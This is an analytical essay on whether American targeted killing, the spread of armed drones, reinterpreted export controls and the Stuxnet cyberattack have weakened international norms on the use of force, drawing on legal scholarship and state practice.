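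The doctrine is hard to reconcile with three judgments of the International Court of Justice, which Schmidt and Trenta read as allowing self-defence on a state's territory only if the armed attack can be attributed to that state. In 2005 the court rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence in Congo because it found too little evidence that Congo was responsible for the rebels' attacks. Supporters of the doctrine answer that Article 51 does not specify who must carry out the attack, and that state practice has changed since 2001. Michael Scharf, an American law professor, argues that the response to Islamic State's attacks in 2015 established a right to respond to armed groups.

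Russia's support for the doctrine has been inconsistent, which suggests that a state that invokes it for itself may not want it to become general law. Russia relied on the doctrine in 2002, when it threatened to attack Chechen fighters in Georgia, but backed away from it when the American-led coalition used the same reasoning in Syria. Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks still counted Russia as an explicit supporter in their 2016 list of states' positions.

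### Counting the states that followed

Schmidt and Trenta tested Brennan's claim of growing recognition by searching the policies and statements of eight other states, four of them American allies and four of them other powers with drone programmes. They looked for five signs of the American reading. The first was a claimed right to use force before any attack and without international authorisation. The other four were references to the nature and immediacy of the threat, a window of opportunity, the harm of missing that window, and the chance of preventing a future disaster.

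| State | Main evidence up to 2018 | Public legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Long-running targeted killings; a Supreme Court ruling that did not require an immediate threat | Defends the practice openly |
| United Kingdom | Drone strike in Syria in 2015 | Attorney general adopted Bethlehem's criteria in 2017 |
| Australia | Intelligence for American strikes | Attorney general agreed with Britain in 2017 |
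| France | Strikes in Syria; a reported "kill list" | Invokes self-defence, without a detailed legal opinion |
| India | Strikes on militants across the Line of Control in Kashmir in 2016 | Claims a right of pre-emption, without a detailed legal opinion |
| Russia | Threats to strike terrorist bases in any region | No explicit support for the American reading |
| China | Considered a drone strike on a drug trafficker, but arrested him | No explicit support for the American reading |
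| Brazil | Surveillance drones only | Criticised American targeting at the UN in 2013 |

Britain provides the best evidence of influence because its government had previously rejected a similar argument. In 2003, the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised that international law did not permit preventive war. As late as 2014, a barrister, Jemima Stratford, told members of Parliament that Britain had not adopted the American version of anticipatory self-defence, which she said was unlawful. Then Britain carried out its own strike in 2015 and had to justify it. In January 2017, the attorney general, Jeremy Wright, argued that an attack could be imminent even if nobody knew where it would happen or what form it would take. Three months later, the Australian attorney general, George Brandis, endorsed this position and called it uncontroversial.

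Some of the influence came from outside the United States, though. The Obama administration cited the Israeli court in its memo on killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born cleric in Yemen, and a British lawyer had written the criteria that Britain adopted.

Schmidt and Trenta conclude that a consensus on a looser standard of imminence is emerging, but not that new customary law exists. Even the weaker conclusion is generous, because they borrow Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third of all states but examine far fewer. They compensate by relying on the importance of the states they chose, although they found no explicit support from China or Russia. The Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 members, has repeatedly declared that Article 51 is restrictive and that states should not reinterpret it. Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA under Bush, said in 2012 that no government agreed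 with the American legal rationale "except for Afghanistan and maybe Israel".

Other scholars see faster change. Fisk and Ramos (2014), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, describe preventive self-defence as a "cascading norm", which more and more states adopt because others have. Currier (2023), in *After Action*, argues that American attempts to loosen the imminence requirement largely failed until the 2000s, when drones and "careful legal gamesmanship" created an unprecedentedly broad allowance for force. Researchers disagree largely because they count different things. A general who praises pre-emption in a strategy paper shows that a state is willing to strike first, which may be enough to establish a trend in military policy. Customary law also requires the state to believe that striking first is legal. In Schmidt and Trenta's sample, only the United States, Israel, Britain and Australia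 clearly meet this test.

Some governments did cite American conduct directly. Vladimir Putin said that if preventive force became a principle of international life, Russia reserved the right to act the same way. India's foreign minister, Yashwant Sinha, argued that India had a much better case for pre-emptive action against Pakistan than the United States had in Iraq. Both statements drew on Bush's doctrine of preventive war, which most states had rejected. Governments can therefore use a legal claim as a precedent even after it has failed to win acceptance. Scharf adds three cases in which states justified attacks on armed groups by citing American practice: Turkey in Iraq and Colombia in Ecuador, both in 2008, and Kenya in Somalia in 2011.

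A shared threat could also explain much of this pattern. India, Israel and Russia all faced attacks by armed groups and had their own reasons to want a looser rule. Brazil had a strong aerospace industry and a drone programme but no comparable terrorist threat, and it did not adopt the American reading. This suggests that having drones does not by itself change a state's view of the law. The threat probably made governments want an exception, and American lawyers gave them a respectable legal argument for one.

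### Half-acknowledged secrecy

For most of a decade the United States did not publicly argue for its new policy. Banka and Quinn argue that "quasi-secrecy", a mixture of official silence, leaks and general public awareness, can help a practice become normal, although one might expect secrecy to prevent this because people cannot accept what they do not know about.

They describe a process in four stages:

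1. The government secretly permits what it used to forbid, as the Bush administration did in September 2001.
2. Journalists report the practice, and officials refuse to confirm or deny it. Apart from one television interview about the Yemen strike, the Bush administration said nothing on the record.
3. Officials leak flattering details. Under Obama, reporters found the White House willing to talk about the drone campaign when the story was about precision.
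4. If opposition stays manageable, the government admits the practice and releases some facts. Brennan did so in April 2012, and official casualty figures followed in 2016.

Opponents of the programme had no agreed facts to argue from, and no official would debate them. Robert Gibbs, Obama's first press secretary, had instructions not to acknowledge that the programme existed. Meanwhile the public got used to reading about drone strikes. By the time the government published its figures, which were much lower than outside estimates, many people may have assumed that Congress and the courts had settled the legal questions years before. In polls, 83 percent of Americans supported Obama's policy in 2012, and 65 percent approved of strikes on suspects abroad in 2013. The Senate intelligence committee voted 13 to 2 to require the CIA to report how many people its strikes killed or injured, but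 the full Senate removed the requirement after the administration lobbied against it.

This account explains how the controversy stayed small, but not whether secrecy was necessary. Americans might have supported open strikes on al-Qaeda just as strongly in 2002. Banka and Quinn do not claim that secrecy was necessary or that officials planned the whole sequence. They also point out that the United States used torture secretly, but torture proved harder to legitimise. Secrecy may help most when the public already sympathises with the policy.

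Their argument is about American voters, courts and legislators, and it does not carry over easily to international law. There, silence counts as acquiescence only if a state has made a claim that calls for a response. Foreign governments could read about the strikes in newspapers, but until Koh gave a short public defence in 2010, they had hardly any official American claim to answer. Pakistan and Yemen had also agreed to take responsibility for early strikes on their own territory, which hid who had carried them out and whether the two governments had consented. Other states' silence in those years is therefore poor evidence that they accepted a new rule.

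A government that hides a practice avoids criticism, but it cannot build customary law from acts it will not admit to. Obama's officials seem to have understood this. Brennan said in 2012 that the United States was "establishing precedents that other nations may follow", and hoped that responsible American conduct would encourage the same elsewhere. By explaining the policy, they gave critics a standard to hold them to and other governments a legal argument to copy.

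### Human Rights Watch and the case for friction

*Not completely the new normal* (Jose 2017) studies how Human Rights Watch tried to stop targeted killing from becoming acceptable. In this case, a government promoted the new norm and campaigners defended the old ones, whereas norm research usually covers campaigners who promote a new norm to reluctant governments.

At first Human Rights Watch tried to block the practice. In a 2010 letter to Obama, it rejected the idea that "the entire world is a battleground" and asked how the CIA decided who was a militant.

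American forces killed bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011. Many governments and officials who had opposed targeted killing celebrated or stayed silent. The UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, said that "justice has been done", but Human Rights Watch said it did not have enough information to judge whether the killing was lawful. In Jose's account, targeted killing started to emerge as a norm at this point because attention shifted from the rights of the target to the people the target might kill.

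Afterwards Human Rights Watch concentrated on narrowing the practice. It asked Obama to take drones away from the CIA, argued that a militant's driver or cook was not a lawful target, and insisted that human rights law applied away from battlefields. In 2012 it also warned that other states might imitate the United States. It asked whether China could lawfully order a strike on a Uighur activist in New York by calling that person a terrorist, if the United States refused extradition. It later cited a December 2013 strike on a wedding procession in Yemen, which may have killed up to 12 civilians, to dispute American claims of precision. The United States conceded some of these demands. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, the dispute had moved from whether the practice was valid to how it should apply. Such a dispute might strengthen the underlying norm, which in this case was the permission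 to kill.

The reaction to bin Laden's killing is weaker evidence of a general change than it seems. Bin Laden had claimed responsibility for mass murder, and few governments wanted to defend him. A government could welcome his death without accepting the legal argument for it, which is the partial agreement Stimmer describes. Reactions to the killing of a less hated person would be better evidence.

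Mathias Großklaus reads the whole record differently in *Friction, not erosion* (2017). The ban on assassination developed among sovereign states and chiefly protected their leaders. Terrorists had never been protected in the same way, so killing them need not weaken the ban. On this view, the arguments after 2001 are friction between sovereignty and liberal values, which had always conflicted.

American officials' language supports this interpretation. They continued to call assassination "repugnant" and "unlawful", and Holder objected to applying the word to drone strikes. They were claiming an exception, which tends to confirm a rule under the International Court of Justice's reasoning in the Nicaragua case. The weakness of the friction view is that the American government had treated these killings as forbidden before 2001, even when the target was bin Laden. The ban therefore covered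 fewer killings in practice, whether or not its core survived. The two views differ most over what would happen if a state killed another state's officials. If the ban still protects officials, such a killing should bring firm protest and few open defences.

### From a general to a head of state

On 3 January 2020, an American drone killed Qasem Soleimani, a serving Iranian general who commanded the Quds Force, near Baghdad airport. American officials first justified the strike by citing imminent attacks, but their letter to the UN Security Council relied mainly on earlier attacks by Iran and the militias it supported. Their justification thus shifted from an imminent threat to a continuing conflict. Iraq protested that the strike had violated its sovereignty, and Russia and China also criticised it. The British foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, defended the American right of self-defence.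 Agnès Callamard, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, concluded that the killing was unlawful.

In September 2025 the United States began destroying boats in the Caribbean that it said were carrying drugs. Donald Trump told Congress that this was self-defence, because drug overdoses kill thousands of Americans every year. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that self-defence usually requires an imminent threat or actual harm, and that the United States had not historically treated drug smuggling as such a threat. The argument strains the meaning of "attack" more than that of "imminent", because if selling a harmful product counts as an armed attack, a state could use force against almost any smuggler. A month later the administration added that it was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, much as the Bush administration had claimed to be at war with al-Qaeda.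 The prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago welcomed the first strike, but Colombia's president called the killings murder, and the foreign minister of France, a US ally, said publicly that the operations violated international law.

American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and flew him to New York for trial. This was a capture rather than a targeted killing, but the legal method was similar. The United States called the raid a law enforcement operation against a man under indictment whom it did not recognise as president. International law does not let a state make arrests in another country without that country's consent, and calling the raid law enforcement does not resolve the legal problem of using military force. Brazil, China, Mexico and Russia condemned it, Argentina's president welcomed it, and the UN secretary-general, António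 Guterres, warned of a dangerous precedent.

Weeks later, an American and Israeli attack on Iran killed Ali Khamenei, the country's supreme leader. Trump justified the attack as a defence against imminent threats. Russia and China condemned the killing. Spain rejected the attack as unilateral, while Australia supported the aim of keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

| Act | Do other states do it more? | Do they defend it as legitimate? | Do objections weaken? |
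|---|---|---|---|
| Killing terrorism suspects abroad | Yes, including Britain and France | Britain in detail, France in general terms | Partly; many critics now seek limits instead of a ban |
| Killing a state's military commander outside open war | Israel has killed Iranian generals | Israel does; Britain defended the Soleimani strike | No clear sign |
| Destroying suspected drug boats | No clear case | A few governments support it | No; allies have objected |
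| Seizing a sitting president | No clear case | Some governments welcomed the result | No clear sign |
| Killing a head of state | Israel took part in the attack | The attackers do; some allies supported their aims | No clear sign |

Only the case in the first row comes close to norm erosion by this standard. In that case, use has spread, some users defend it with the American argument, and part of the opposition has moved from prohibition to regulation. The newer cases are too recent to show whether other states will follow. Protest from Russia or China is weak evidence of a norm's strength when the accused is their rival. The response of American allies is better evidence. Several have supported the goal of an operation without endorsing its legal basis, which leaves later states a precedent in conduct but no agreed rule.

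The Khamenei killing is the hardest of these cases for the friction view. Banka and Quinn left heads of state out of their study because targeting one is the clearest possible violation of the American ban. Officials narrowed that ban after 2001 by distinguishing terrorists from foreign leaders, but this distinction protects leaders much less if "imminent threat" can describe a government as well as a bomb-maker.

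## Imitation and arms supply: armed drones

The United States first used an armed drone in combat in Afghanistan in October 2001. The British campaign group Drone Wars UK reports in *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread* that 54 states had armed drones of the same general type by November 2026. Lushenko (2022) writes in *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* that the American strike in Yemen in 2002 "set a dangerous precedent", and adds that over 100 countries now possess drones of some kind.

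This suggests that the American example caused the spread, but buying a drone, using it and killing people abroad with it are separate decisions, and the United States may have influenced some much more than others. The legal argument for such killings can also spread without the weapon. According to Scharf, Turkey cited American practice to justify its attacks in 2008, and Kenya did the same in 2011. Turkey received its first armed drones only in 2016, and Kenya only in 2024.

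### How the use of a weapon spreads

When one state uses a new weapon, other governments learn what it can do. A drone can watch a road for many hours, show its crew who is travelling on it and fire a missile without risking a pilot, which is clearly useful to a government fighting insurgents in remote areas. A manufacturer whose drones have just done well in a war will find it easier to sell them to such a government. Once the new owner has carried out a strike, it can answer its critics by pointing to the states that did so earlier.

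This process can stop at any point. Jordan bought six Chinese drones in 2016, was unhappy with them and put them up for sale. Turkmenistan has shown its drones in parades, but may never have made them operational. China makes and exports armed drones, yet Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) finds no indication that China has used one to carry out a strike.

Turkey's drone exports are the clearest example of this process. Azerbaijan ordered Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones in June 2020 and used them that autumn against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. International Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (2024) also describes the TB2 as effective in Libya and Ukraine, and as generally cheaper or better than rival models. The number of states with armed drones more than doubled in the three years after the war in Nagorno-Karabakh, and most of the new owners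 bought from Turkey. These governments had known about American drone strikes for almost twenty years, but many bought drones only after Turkey had shown that a much cheaper model could win battles.

### How many states have armed drones

Drone Wars UK counts medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, which are large, remote-controlled and reusable. The American Reaper and the TB2 are typical. The count leaves out one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target. Its total of 54 includes an armed group, the Libyan National Army.

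| Date | States with armed MALE drones | States that had used them across borders | States that had used them at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2021 | 20 | – | – |
| May 2022 | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| March 2023 | 34 | 12 | 11 |
| End of 2023 | 43 | 12 | 15 |
| March 2025 | 48 | – | – |
| November 2026 | 54 | – | – |

In *Who's Next To Borrow from America's Drone Strike "Playbook"?*, Boghani (2016) named seven states that had used drones in combat by August 2016: the United States, Britain, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Nigeria and Pakistan. Totals depend heavily on how armed drones are defined. The Australian Army Research Centre counts 118 countries with armed military drones, more than twice as many as Drone Wars UK, presumably because it includes smaller and one-way drones.

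The table shows that 17 more states acquired armed drones between May 2022 and the end of 2023. The number that had used them for strikes at home rose from nine to 15, but the number that had struck across a border rose only from 11 to 12. The American practice of killing people in other countries had alarmed lawyers, but very few of the new owners took it up in those years. The cross-border figure overstates the resemblance to American practice because it includes ordinary fighting between armies.

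Drone Wars UK believes that states are increasingly launching drone strikes outside their own borders. In January 2026, a human rights group reported that a drone strike by Djibouti had injured three civilians inside Ethiopia, and in October Niger accused Chad of a strike that killed two civilians on its territory.

Growth has also slowed since 2023. Drone Wars UK suggests that Turkey's main manufacturer, Baykar, may be unable to build drones any faster, that most states that want armed drones and can afford them may already have them, or that governments may be waiting to see whether one-way drones are a better purchase.

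### Who supplies them

The United States and Israel were once almost alone in the armed drone field, but neither sold many of the armed drones that spread after 2010. Between 2013 and 2018, eleven states acquired armed drones, nine of them from China. Turkey then became the leading supplier, providing drones to 21 of the 28 states that Drone Wars UK lists as new operators over the past five years. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States between 2018 and 2023. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye leads as top drone supplier* puts Turkey's share of these sales at 65 percent, China's at 26 percent and America's at 8 percent.

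Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) names Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt as the main buyers of China's armed drones, and only Pakistan is otherwise a major importer of Chinese arms. Iran has sold less, but Ethiopia, Sudan and Russia have all received its larger drones while at war. Israel long refused to admit that its drones were armed. Palestinians began reporting Israeli drone strikes in 2004, and Israeli officials first acknowledged such strikes in July 2022. According to JNS, Israel leads the world in sales of one-way attack drones.

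Price explains much of Turkey's success. Morocco agreed in 2021 to pay $70 million for 13 TB2s, or a little over $5 million each. Germany has ordered eight American SeaGuardians for €1.9 billion, or more than €200 million each. The SeaGuardian is a larger aircraft and the two contracts probably cover different equipment and support, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Still, many governments could afford the Moroccan deal but not the German one.

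*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) provides the best statistical evidence, covering 1994 to 2019. It finds that both security threats, such as terrorism, and a country's type of government affect whether it seeks armed drones. Type of government mattered only from 2011, when non-democracies became significantly more likely than democracies to obtain them. Horowitz and colleagues attribute this change to China's entry into the market. American strikes had been public knowledge for years by then, but now there was a willing seller. This doesn't rule out American influence, since governments may have wanted armed drones ever since they saw what American ones could do, but had to wait for a seller.

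### The warnings from Washington

American officials expected other states to imitate them. Brennan said in 2012 that the United States was setting precedents, and that not all the nations that followed would share its interests or "the premium we put on protecting human life". Osburn (2013), in an opinion piece for the advocacy group Human Rights First, took those nations to be China, Russia and Iran. Osburn agreed with the warning and thought the problem had already begun, because drones were spreading faster than norms to govern them and American practice was "setting the rules of the road by default".

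*Clarifying the Rules for Targeted Killing*, a 2016 RAND report by Davis, McNerney and Greenberg, found that American officials had left their interpretations of international law ambiguous and their policy statements inconsistent. It also found that officials had set general conditions for foreign buyers of American drones and were willing to let international norms arise from what countries did, including the United States.

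The RAND researchers then showed the effect of this ambiguity by asking which of a set of real American strikes different readings of the law would allow. A permissive reading allowed all of them and a restrictive reading allowed none. A government that wanted to follow the American example could therefore choose almost any standard and claim an American source for it.

In 2013, the Obama administration adopted strict rules for strikes outside war zones, requiring "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. But these limits were policy, and the administration's reading of the law stayed much broader. Another government or a later American president could rely on that legal reading without the limits. Davis and colleagues proposed that states with drones agree to restrict their own operations in return for restraint by others. Ashley Deeks, a former State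 Department lawyer, told Boghani that a clear legal justification makes abuse by other states "slightly harder" but is no failsafe.

### How the United States reinterpreted its own export rules

The main international limit on drone sales is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the United States and six other countries set up in 1987 to slow the spread of vehicles that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium explains that they included drones because people at the time expected them to be another way to deliver such weapons. The regime is voluntary, and each of its 35 current members applies the shared guidelines through its own laws.

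Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains that the guidelines divide drones into two categories. Category I covers drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, including the Reaper. Members should apply "a strong presumption to deny" any export of these and make exceptions only rarely. They have more freedom to sell the less capable drones in Category II. China is not a member, but it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* reports China's claim that the drones it exports fall just below the Category I limits.

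From 2017 the United States asked the other MTCR members to relax the rules for slower drones. In July 2020 the first Trump administration acted alone, announcing that it would treat certain Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 kilometres an hour. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) traces the decision to years of lobbying by American manufacturers. The Biden administration kept the policy and issued looser guidance of its own in January 2025.

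In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further by announcing that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. The MTCR does not cover crewed aircraft, so its presumption of denial would no longer apply to drones. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that an official told Reuters the aim was to stop ceding the market to Turkey and China. The most immediate beneficiary was Saudi Arabia, which had asked for more than 100 MQ-9 Reaper drones. The Commerce Department has also eased its controls on some drones and their components, a change that the law firm Steptoe describes as partly a response to foreign competition.

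The government left the text unchanged and reclassified what it restricts, the same method American lawyers had used on the word "imminent". Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could legitimise later relaxing them for conventionally armed missiles. Drone Wars UK predicted in *Drone footage shows 'manifestly unlawful' US strike on civilians* that other states would similarly reinterpret arms control treaties in their own favour.

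Supporters of the change think that American restraint was the mistake. They argue that if a state is going to buy an armed drone anyway, it is better that the seller attaches conditions. CNAS (2017) recommended treating drones more like ordinary aircraft and selling armed ones to close allies that accepted principles for their proper use. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* describes the targeted spread of American drones and missiles as part of the solution and calls for deeper reform of the regime.

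American restraint in exporting armed drones clearly failed to stop their spread, but it is much less certain that American sales would have made other states use them more carefully. The United States sold armed drones mainly to close allies such as Britain, France and Italy, so good conduct by these buyers may only show that it chose them well. Saudi Arabia would be a better test, but Drone Wars UK's November 2026 entry for the country lists Chinese and Turkish armed drones and no American ones.

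The new policy came too late to explain most of the spread, because 48 states already had armed drones by March 2025. The Obama administration had already proposed shared standards for drone exports in 2016. The Center for Public Integrity reports that 53 countries supported the idea, but that the talks produced nothing and China never joined them. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* confirms that no binding instrument deals specifically with armed drones.

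### What later users did with their drones

Few later users of armed drones adopted anything like the American model of killing specific people in another country, away from any battlefield, and calling it self-defence. More of them would probably have done so if American practice were the main cause of the spread of armed drones.

| State | First known strike | Source of its drones | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
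| United Kingdom | 2008 | United States | War in Afghanistan and Iraq; killing of suspects in Syria in 2015 |
| Pakistan | 2015 | Own model based on a Chinese design; later China and Turkey | Militants at home |
| Nigeria | 2016 | China, later Turkey | Insurgents at home |
| Turkey | 2016 | Own industry | Kurdish militants at home, in Iraq and in Syria |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | Turkey | War with Armenian forces |
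| Ethiopia | 2021 | China, Turkey and Iran | Civil war |

Britain is the clearest imitator. British pilots had flown American Predators over Iraq in a joint task force since 2004, and Britain bought its own Reapers from the United States in 2007. When David Cameron announced in 2015 that a British drone had killed British members of Islamic State in Syria, he invoked an "inherent right to self-protection" and said Britain had never before used a military asset in a country where it was not at war. Even so, a parliamentary inquiry stressed that Britain, unlike the United States, did not consider itself in a global war against the group.

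Pakistan saw American drone strikes more closely than almost any other country because many of them took place in its tribal areas. Its own first drone strikes hit militants in the same region. Pakistan probably learned something about the weapon from the Americans, but it did not need their legal argument because it was striking on its own territory.

Nigeria's first drone strike, in February 2016, hit a large gathering of vehicles in the Sambisa Forest that the air force believed was an ammunition dump for the Islamist group Boko Haram. The Scholars Strategy Network's *U.S. Drone Tactics and Global Precedents in the Fight Against Terror* argues that states using drones against terrorists have copied American tactics. Its particular concern is "signature strikes", which target unidentified people because of their behaviour, such as meeting in large numbers. Nigeria's later record fits this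 description. A strike in December 2023 killed at least 85 civilians at a religious festival, and local and human rights organisations say another in April 2026 killed at least 100.

These cases show that Nigeria is making a similar error, but an air force can mistake a crowd for an enemy force without following an American example. The cases would be better evidence of imitation if Nigerian officers had trained in the American method or cited it.

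Outside the Western alliance's joint campaigns, Turkey comes closest to the American pattern. It has struck an armed group across its borders for years, but its long conflict with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) gives it its own reason to do so, and it has also used drones against the PKK in at least 11 of its own provinces. When UN investigators asked in 2023 about an apparent breach of sanctions on Somalia, Turkey replied that its drones there served "the fight against terrorism". American officials talk the same way, but so do most governments that fight insurgents.

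In Ethiopia and Azerbaijan, drones served as cheap air power in wars over territory. Theussen's *Drones and International Law* points out that drones on an active battlefield come under the same rules as any other weapon. Whether a strike there is lawful or criminal doesn't depend on the claims the United States made about Yemen.

Some recent operations look more like American targeted killing. A strike by the Democratic Republic of the Congo in early 2026 killed Willy Ngoma, spokesperson of the rebel group M23. In June a Moroccan drone killed Lahbib Mohamed Abdelaziz, a commander of the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara. Both governments struck enemies in long-running territorial conflicts, so neither strike was as far from a battlefield as the American strikes were.

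### Whether the legal norms collapsed

Theussen (2023), in *International law is dead, long live international law*, looks at state practice beyond the United States and finds that the demise of the norms on the use of force "seems overstated". States interpret these norms very differently and sometimes appear to ignore them, but Theussen concludes that the law can still regulate what states do.

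The figures on use support this conclusion, at least up to the end of 2023. The UN Charter bans force between states, so a government that bombs insurgents on its own territory isn't challenging that ban, however brutal the bombing. Armed drones could therefore spread to dozens of countries without weakening the norm that the American strikes had put under pressure.

Reactions to cross-border strikes also show that the norm against them still holds despite violations, because victims still protest. When Niger protested in October 2026, Chad denied the allegations and did not claim a right to strike. Algeria accused Morocco of killing three people in an attack on trucks in 2021, and in April 2026 Iran complained to the UN Security Council about alleged strikes by the United Arab Emirates.

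The norm that protects civilians is in more trouble. Drone Wars UK links 11 of the 17 African states that operate armed drones to serious civilian casualties, and complains that diplomats and the international press have paid little or no attention. It fears that other governments will come to expect the same impunity. The silence may reflect inattention more than acceptance. Lushenko found that French drone strikes in Africa received 60 percent less media coverage than American ones, although both countries used the same type of drone against the same threat. If even French strikes receive so little notice, a lack of protest about Burkina Faso or Mali is weak evidence of what other states consider legitimate. But inattention may embolden a government deciding whether to risk a strike about as much as acceptance would.

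### What would have spread without the American example

Armed drones would almost certainly have spread without the American campaign, though perhaps later. Israel was using them within a few years of the first American strike, and it had its own enemies and its own industry. *Turkey's Drone Industry* (Sainz 2026) attributes Turkey's rise to state-backed production after foreign sanctions. Turkey could also use the drones against the PKK. China had both commercial and strategic reasons to export them.

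Drone strikes at home and on battlefields would probably have spread as well. Governments had bombed insurgents from aircraft long before drones existed, and cheap drones let poorer governments do it more often.

Several European governments flew drones for years without arming them, which makes them a stricter test. Italy had unarmed Predators from 2005. The United States approved the sale of armed Reapers to Italy in 2015, but budget problems and political opposition delayed the project until late 2023. France flew unarmed Reapers from 2014 and carried out its first armed drone strike in Mali in December 2019. The Dutch parliament voted to arm its drones in April 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Germany agreed to buy armed drones the same year after a long public debate. If the American example had been enough, these close allies should have armed their drones much sooner. The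 war in Ukraine seems to have mattered more, at least in the Dutch case.

The American contribution was probably largest in the killing of suspects outside recognised wars. Britain depended on the United States for its drones, much of its early experience and part of its legal argument. Without these, the British strike of 2015 would have been less likely and harder to defend. France also used American drones to kill a named enemy, the al-Qaeda leader Abdelmalek Droukdal, in 2020. The cases are few, but both countries are permanent members of the UN Security Council, and their conduct makes a practice seem respectable in a way that the conduct of Chad or Djibouti does not.

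States now also have other examples to copy. According to CFR, Iran has fired thousands of one-way attack drones at Israel, American bases and other countries in the region during the 2026 war. This way of fighting draws little on the Reaper model. American engineers have even copied Iran, basing the LUCAS attack drone on its Shahed-136.

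## Acting in secret without stating a rule: offensive cyber operations

Governments rarely admit to offensive cyber operations, in which a state uses code to disrupt or destroy another country's computers or the machinery they control. American drone strikes were only partly secret, and officials eventually gave speeches whose arguments other governments could borrow. Officials often give no such speech after a cyber operation. The victim may also keep quiet because it is embarrassed, unsure who was responsible, or unwilling to reveal how much it knows.

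A secret cyber operation contributes almost nothing to customary law, because no state has claimed a right that others could accept or reject. Rivals can still learn that the operation worked and that nobody punished it, and sometimes they can study its code.

### How Stuxnet worked

In the summer of 2010, security experts began studying malicious software that they named Stuxnet. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in reactors and, at much higher purity, in bombs. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015) reprints the 2012 New York Times report on the operation. According to people who took part, the idea dated from 2006, when George W. Bush saw few good options for dealing with Iran. American and Israeli agencies wrote the code, and the Americans tested it on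 centrifuges that Libya had surrendered. Barack Obama inherited the programme and ordered it to speed up.

The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the code had to travel on removable drives or contractors' laptops. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how the code spread through ordinary computers, took over the industrial controllers that run the plant's equipment, and made the equipment damage itself.

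Stuxnet had two main versions. The earlier one closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges, while operators saw recorded readings from normal operation. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) dates this version to late 2007 or earlier. The later version sped up the rotors from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 84,600 for about a quarter of an hour, and a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. Langner found that this version did not replay recordings, though popular accounts often merge the two.

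Langner thinks the attackers deliberately kept the damage low. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had 5,000 more in stock, so destroying all the running machines at once would have set it back roughly two years, the same delay he estimates for the slow sabotage. But the slow method also made Iranian engineers doubt their own competence.

### What it damaged

Stuxnet's physical results are much less certain than its method. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, infer from international inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. The motor speeds in the code closely match those of Iran's centrifuges. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant had the type of motor equipment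 the code checks for, and up to ten percent of Iran's centrifuges broke every year anyway. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the same months.

The New York Times gives a similar figure, nearly 1,000 centrifuges out of 5,000, but puts the loss in the weeks after the code became public in 2010. The dates differ, so the two figures do not really confirm each other. The institute later concluded, in a passage quoted by Iran Times, that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme and slowed its expansion but did not stop the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

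Stuxnet also infected roughly 100,000 computers around the world. American officials blamed its escape from Natanz on a programming error. Langner considers that explanation technically impossible and thinks contractors carried Stuxnet from one client to the next.

### A precedent that nobody explained

The United States had "never admitted" using cyberweapons when the New York Times published its report. Senior officials talked to the newspaper anonymously, and Langner thought they were eager to take credit. The Justice Department responded with a leak investigation. General James Cartwright, who had helped present the idea to Bush, pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to the FBI about contacts with reporters, and Obama later pardoned him.

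Obama knew that the attacks were taking the United States into new territory, according to participants in the meetings, much as earlier presidents had with atomic weapons. Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, said that "somebody crossed the Rubicon" but did not say who. A public justification could have kept the precedent narrow. Natanz was operating in defiance of UN Security Council resolutions and contained illegally obtained equipment, so the United States could have claimed a right to sabotage only plants of that kind. But it would also have had to admit to what many lawyers consider an unlawful use of force. By saying nothing, it avoided that admission and left other governments to decide what the precedent permitted.

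Iran did not make a legal case either, or invoke its right of self-defence. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad acknowledged problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges", and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of the atomic energy organisation, said that Iranian staff had caught the virus before it did any harm. The *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts could not agree on whether Stuxnet was serious enough to trigger the right of self-defence. Its legal status stayed unresolved, although its code became some of the most thoroughly studied in the world.

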